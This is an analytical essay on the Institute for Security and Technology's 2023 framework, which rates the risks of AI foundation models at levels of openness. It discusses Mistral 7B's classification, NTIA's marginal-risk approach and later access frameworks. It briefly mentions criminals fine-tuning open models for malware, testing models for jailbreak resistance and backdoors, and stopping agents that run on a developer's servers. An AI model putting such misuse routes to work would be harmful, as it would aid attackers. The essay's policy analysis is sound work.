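The distinction between upstream and downstream risk is meant to help policymakers decide whom to regulate. Upstream risk usually comes from what developers fail to do, such as enforcing their safeguards, while downstream risk usually comes from what users do, such as fine-tuning a model (training it further on new examples) for fraud. The labels don't always fit. For example, capability overhang counts as upstream, but its rating jumps at Level 4 because users can modify the model.

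In the conclusion, Brammer uses the distinction to argue for caution. Most benefits of openness are downstream, and users, labs and regulators must spend time and money to obtain them. Most of the risks arise at least partly upstream, or from misuse that one person or a small group can carry out cheaply. Some of the harm may be irreversible. Brammer therefore argues that developers should look for ways to obtain the benefits without unrestricted release, such as structured access, gating and limits on how many requests a user can make. Regulators could also make developers and users liable for harm.

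The report doesn't define "structured access" clearly enough. Brammer uses the term to mean gradually opening more parts of a model, which is close to staged release. Solaiman uses it to mean API access that lets researchers study a model while the developer tracks what they do. The argument works better with Solaiman's meaning, because a staged release can end with the whole model being public.

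The argument is fairly convincing for safety research, since approved researchers can find many flaws without owning a copy of the model. It is weaker for competition, because a start-up that builds on another company's API depends on a possible rival that can raise prices or withdraw access. Solaiman had already warned that gating leaves critical decisions with the developer and so helps to concentrate power. The ratings can't settle the question, because they don't measure how much of each benefit remains under restricted access.

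According to the report, later work would identify the most effective ways to reduce the risks. *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (Kangeter, 2024) began with malicious use.

### Where Mistral 7B belongs

A model belongs at Level 5 if anyone can download its weights but the developer keeps the training data secret. Brammer says that downloadable models typically come without some components, such as training datasets, whereas a fully open model must make "all aspects of the system" accessible. Solaiman also says that the main difference between downloadable and fully open systems is that developers of downloadable systems withhold components such as training data.

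Mistral 7B is such a model, yet the report puts it at Level 6. The French company Mistral AI released it on 27 September 2023 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, modification and redistribution. In *Mistral 7B* (2023), the company announced the model and code for running it, but no training data. A paper of the same title by Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) describes the model's architecture and test results but does not identify the data used for its main training.

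The omission was deliberate. On 12 October 2023, two months before IST published its report, a member of Mistral's staff told a Hugging Face user that the dataset was not public (Andriy, 2023, *What was the dataset used to pretrain Mistral-7B?*). According to Mistral AI's *Does Mistral disclose its training datasets*, the company keeps the data private to protect its intellectual property and the quality of its models.

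Mistral withheld both its training code and its training data. Brammer's list of commonly released components includes training code, so the missing code counts against the Level 6 classification, though a defender could point out that the list does not mention training data. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) rates the parts of the model separately, listing the weights and the code for running it as open and the training code and data as closed.

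BLOOM, the report's other example for Level 6, is a much better fit. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the model's developers documented a training collection of 498 datasets. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) accompanied the release of a large part of that collection.

Moving Mistral 7B from Level 6 to Level 5 lowers four of its six risk ratings from high to medium-high: malicious use, capability overhang, compliance failure and taking the human out of the loop. The race to the bottom stays high, and bias stays medium.

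These changes don't match the practical difference between the levels. Someone who wants to misuse Mistral 7B needs its weights, which are public whichever level it belongs to. Withholding training data mainly hinders people looking for the causes of bias, but bias is one of the two ratings that stay the same.

The level also does not indicate what safeguards a model has. Mistral AI said that the chat version had no moderation mechanism, so an attacker had little to remove. Jiang and colleagues later found that the chat version refused all 175 unsafe requests in a test when given a recommended set of standing instructions, but anyone running the model can leave those instructions out.

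Another problem with Brammer's single scale is that it combines who can get a model with how much the developer discloses about it. This is why it ranks Mistral 7B as more open than OPT-175B. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large scale language models with OPT-175B* describes OPT-175B as trained on publicly available data and released with its training code, under a licence limited to research. Outsiders could learn more about how Meta made OPT-175B than about how Mistral made its model, but fewer of them could obtain it. Separate ratings for access and disclosure would avoid this problem, and access to the weights would matter most for malicious use.

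## How the report fared in the debate over open-weight models

A US government agency cited the IST report about ten weeks after publication, which is quick for a think-tank paper. The report's later influence is hard to find. Later researchers mostly took the idea of a gradient from Solaiman or built their own frameworks. The agency later judged open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning how much risk releasing a model adds compared with what people could already do without it.

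### Press coverage and citations

Two trade publications covered the report in December 2023. Nihill's *Open access to AI foundational models poses various security and compliance risks* summarised the levels and the warning that a developer cannot take back a fully open model. Mitchell's (2023) *Tech security group examines risks from increased access to AI foundation models* described the working group and its outreach to companies and universities. Nihill quoted only the report, so the article is evidence that the report received attention, not that outside experts agreed with it.

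The government citation came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. In October 2023 President Biden had ordered the department to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights. NTIA opened the consultation in February 2024 with a request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The request cites Brammer for the points that open models have helped create a growing ecosystem, that malicious actors can use them to do harm, and that a lack of monitoring may worsen problems such as sexual images made without consent. NTIA credited Solaiman and a Stanford paper, rather than Brammer, for the idea that openness comes in "gradients".

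NTIA used the report to support the claim that open models carry risks. It did not adopt the report's seven levels or ratings, and it listed many benefits of open models in the same document.

The consultation drew 332 comments. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, mentioned Brammer's report only in a footnote about NTIA's citation of it. NTIA's final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), does not cite IST where it discusses the spectrum of openness, marginal risk or misuse by hackers and weapon-makers. It uses the Llama 2 experiment that Brammer relied on, but cites the original paper.

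No one seems to have published a detailed critique of IST's ratings, friendly or hostile. Defenders of open weights objected to a general way of assessing risk, and IST's report was one example of it.

### Total risk and marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the rival approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They wanted to know how much open models raise a risk compared with closed models and older tools such as search engines. Their method has six steps for each threat:

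1. Define the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

IST rated the total risk at each level of access. Suppose criminals break into 1,000 companies a year with existing tools, and a new open model raises this to 1,020. The total risk is 1,020 break-ins a year, and the marginal risk is 20. Comparing IST's ratings for an API and a fully open model shows what open release adds to restricted release, which is part of the marginal risk. But the comparison leaves out everything else an attacker could use.

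One example is the use of AI to find software flaws that hackers can exploit. IST rates the risk of malicious use of a fully open model as high, whatever other tools hackers have. An analyst of marginal risk would note that hackers already have free tools such as Metasploit, that some closed models can find flaws too, and that defenders can use the same open model. When NTIA considered this case in 2024, it judged the marginal risk uncertain and thought the largest near-term increase might be in phishing and similar deception.

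The marginal risk of releasing an open-weight model can change as the alternatives to it change. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a programme that OpenAI launched in February 2026 to give vetted security researchers models with fewer restrictions. If someone released an equally capable open-weight model, everybody would gain abilities that OpenAI reserves for people it has checked. Even an analyst who was relaxed about open models in 2024 could therefore judge the marginal risk of such a release to be large.

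Marginal risk also varies between kinds of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues found stronger evidence that open models add to the risk of sexual images made without consent, because people had quickly adapted the open image model Stable Diffusion to make them. IST gave malicious use a single rating, which doesn't distinguish these images from threats with weaker evidence.

IST's side has two good replies, the first of which is that small additions accumulate. If ten releases each added 20 break-ins a year, the total would be 200, but an agency that compared each model only with its predecessors would see 20 every time. NTIA risks this error by counting only risks beyond those of models already released, although it also warns that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release another. The reply is weaker if all ten models offer attackers much the same help, since the first would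 then account for most of the added break-ins.

The other reply, that nobody can recall released weights, is stronger. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence for restricting a model may arrive only after its release. NTIA acknowledged this. Waiting for evidence is less risky when a model is offered through an API, because the developer can withdraw access if it finds a serious problem.

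### What NTIA decided, and US policy since

The marginal-risk approach had wide support during the inquiry. A month after NTIA asked for comments, its head, Alan Davidson, said the agency had "already learned" the importance of marginal risk, according to CDO Magazine's *NTIA Seeks Feedback on Risks and Benefits of Open Weight AI Models*. Meta and Databricks, which publish open models, argued for the approach. So did the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which was worried about biological misuse and had no such commercial interest.

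In July 2024 NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the models, set thresholds for action and keep enough expert staff to respond. Developers could continue releasing weights in the meantime.

NTIA included a sample decision grid that plots how much training a person would need to make a weapon with AI's help, from a doctorate down to none, against how easily that person could get the materials. If someone with a master's degree could do it with materials obtained from a specialist supplier without legal restrictions, officials would consider restricting either certain models or the materials. In IST's matrix, access determines the risk rating, whereas NTIA starts from the harm and treats limits on access as one possible response. NTIA's approach is more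 useful to an official choosing between policies.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, called on the government to encourage open-weight models, partly so that other countries would build on American models. The plan went further than NTIA, which had supported open release for the time being while preparing for possible limits.

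Official concern has also moved towards foreign models. According to Hurel and colleagues, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation received a new focus on national security in 2025, which includes checking rival countries' AI systems for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour. IST's 2023 report was mainly about what people might do with a model after downloading it, rather than about dangers to those people, such as backdoors.

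Federal policy in 2026 still seems to leave the decision to release weights to developers. In February, *Beyond the Binary* reported that safety practices differed widely between developers and between countries, and that there was no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly. Neither the structured access that IST preferred nor the thresholds that NTIA wanted have become the rule.

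### Later work on access

Researchers have since criticized the idea of a single scale from closed to open, though rarely in response to IST. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, do not cite IST in their 64 references. They credit work on a "spectrum of access" with improving the debate, but warn that the idea can suggest that uses grow in step with access, or that the same pattern holds in every field. They instead distinguish which part of the model a developer shares, what people may do with it, and who gets it.

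This criticism applies only partly to IST's ratings, because some of them fall as access increases. But IST assumed that one order of access levels suits every risk. Kembery and colleagues want evaluators to test the same model under different kinds of access and measure how its dangerous abilities and resistance to jailbreaks change. Such tests could replace some of the expert judgement behind IST's matrix.

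*Beyond Release* cites IST once, in passing, as an example of research on release decisions, and credits the gradient to Solaiman, its own lead author. It adds the question of whether people can actually use what a developer has released, which depends on three things:

- **Resourcing:** the hardware and money needed to run the model.
- **Technical usability:** how much skill a user needs.
- **Utility:** how well the model suits the task, for example in the user's language.

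Cost alone can greatly affect how many people are able to run a model. Running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 in early 2025, even with its weights stored at reduced precision. A small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 runs on a personal computer. Both are downloadable, and IST would rate both medium-high for malicious use, although far more people can run the small one. The large model may still be more dangerous if a well-funded group uses it, so a good assessment would need to consider both how many people can run a model and how capable it is.

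The matrix most similar to IST's is the "Access–Risk Matrix" that Hurel and colleagues published in May 2026 for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They drew on 39 experts and rated security risks as low, medium or high for different types of access. None of their 79 footnotes cites IST, although Markus Anderljung, a contributor to IST's report, also took part in their project. The RUSI matrix covers only outside evaluators' access to closed models, so it can't confirm or refute IST's ratings for open ones.

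Hurel and colleagues improve on IST's method. They define a high rating as one where an attack would be significantly harder without that type of access, which is close to a measure of marginal risk. They also give sources for many of their ratings and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. They found the greatest overall risk where evaluators can change a model's internal parameters, which fits IST's view that risk jumps once users can modify a model.

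### IST's follow-up reports

*IST's Efforts in an Age of AI* (2024) called the matrix "novel", which is fair for the risk ratings but not for the gradient. IST moved from rating risks to reducing them. Kangeter divided a model's life into seven stages, from collecting data to maintaining the finished product, and looked for ways to prevent malicious use at each one. A useful clarification was that a risk and its remedy can arise at different stages. For example, users commit fraud, but a developer may be able to make it harder during training.

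Kangeter repeated the finding that potential harm generally rises with access, but gave openness more credit for transparency and collaboration, which can help people develop better safeguards. According to its *AI foundation models* page, the Institute for Security and Technology had concentrated on risks in 2023 because the benefits of openness were "generally well understood". Kembery and colleagues disagreed, calling the benefits of different kinds of access "highly unclear".

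The recommendations changed more than the diagnosis. Brammer had argued for structured access and gating. Kangeter's list of measures includes security audits, rewards for finding flaws, whistleblower protection and human oversight of risky applications, but no limit on releasing weights. This is a retreat from the 2023 report's most controversial advice, though IST never announced a change of position.

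The report also leaves a gap at the deployment stage, where two of its three measures involve monitoring the model for misuse. A developer can't do this once people run the model on their own computers. Kangeter accepted that restrictions on use are much harder to enforce for fully open models, and advised against adding ineffective measures just to fill a gap. As a result, the report is least helpful at the levels that Brammer rated most dangerous.

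IST's next study, *Navigating AI Compliance*, looked for lessons in companies' past failures to follow rules in other industries, then proposed ways to avoid such failures. IST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) drew on Kangeter's report to comment on draft guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another Commerce Department agency. It asked for a new practice of checking whether efforts to find and reduce misuse work. By then IST was trying more to influence how developers manage risk than whether they release weights.

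### Which ratings have held up

The ratings for compliance failure have held up best, partly because a developer cannot enforce its rules on copies it does not control, which makes the ratings close to true by definition.

The general rise in malicious use also looks right. The creator of WormGPT, a tool for criminals that appeared in 2023, claimed to have built it by training the open model GPT-J on data about malware. But the low-medium rating for API access now looks too low, because access to a capable closed model can be more useful to an attacker than full control of a weak open one. Hurel and colleagues describe a case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025, in which a criminal used the company's closed model Claude to automate password theft and network attacks, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations.

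Known cases probably exaggerate closed models' share of misuse, because their developers can see how customers use them. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers using its models, and that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running downloaded copies. Misuse of an open-weight model may leave no record. The published cases therefore show that APIs are riskier than IST thought, but not that they are as risky as open weights.

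The gap between open and closed models matters for capability overhang, or unforeseen abilities. Commenters told NTIA in 2024 that open models took about six to 18 months to match closed ones. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind. New abilities therefore tend to appear first in closed models, which counts against IST's low rating for API access. The delay gives governments some warning of what open models will soon be able to do, but only a few months to prepare a defence.

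The evidence on a race to the bottom is mixed. *Beyond Release* describes competitive pressure after the release of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable model, which supports IST's claim that open models push rivals to move faster. But pressure to lower prices or release sooner does not prove that companies cut corners on safety.

The report's low rating for taking the human out of the loop through an API has held up worst. In 2024 NTIA did not discuss loss of control in depth because it considered AI agents too limited. Developers now sell agents that write and run code through closed services, so a customer can hand over a long series of decisions to one without downloading the weights. Closed services still have a real advantage over open weights, because the developer can stop an agent that runs on its servers if it notices the problem in time.
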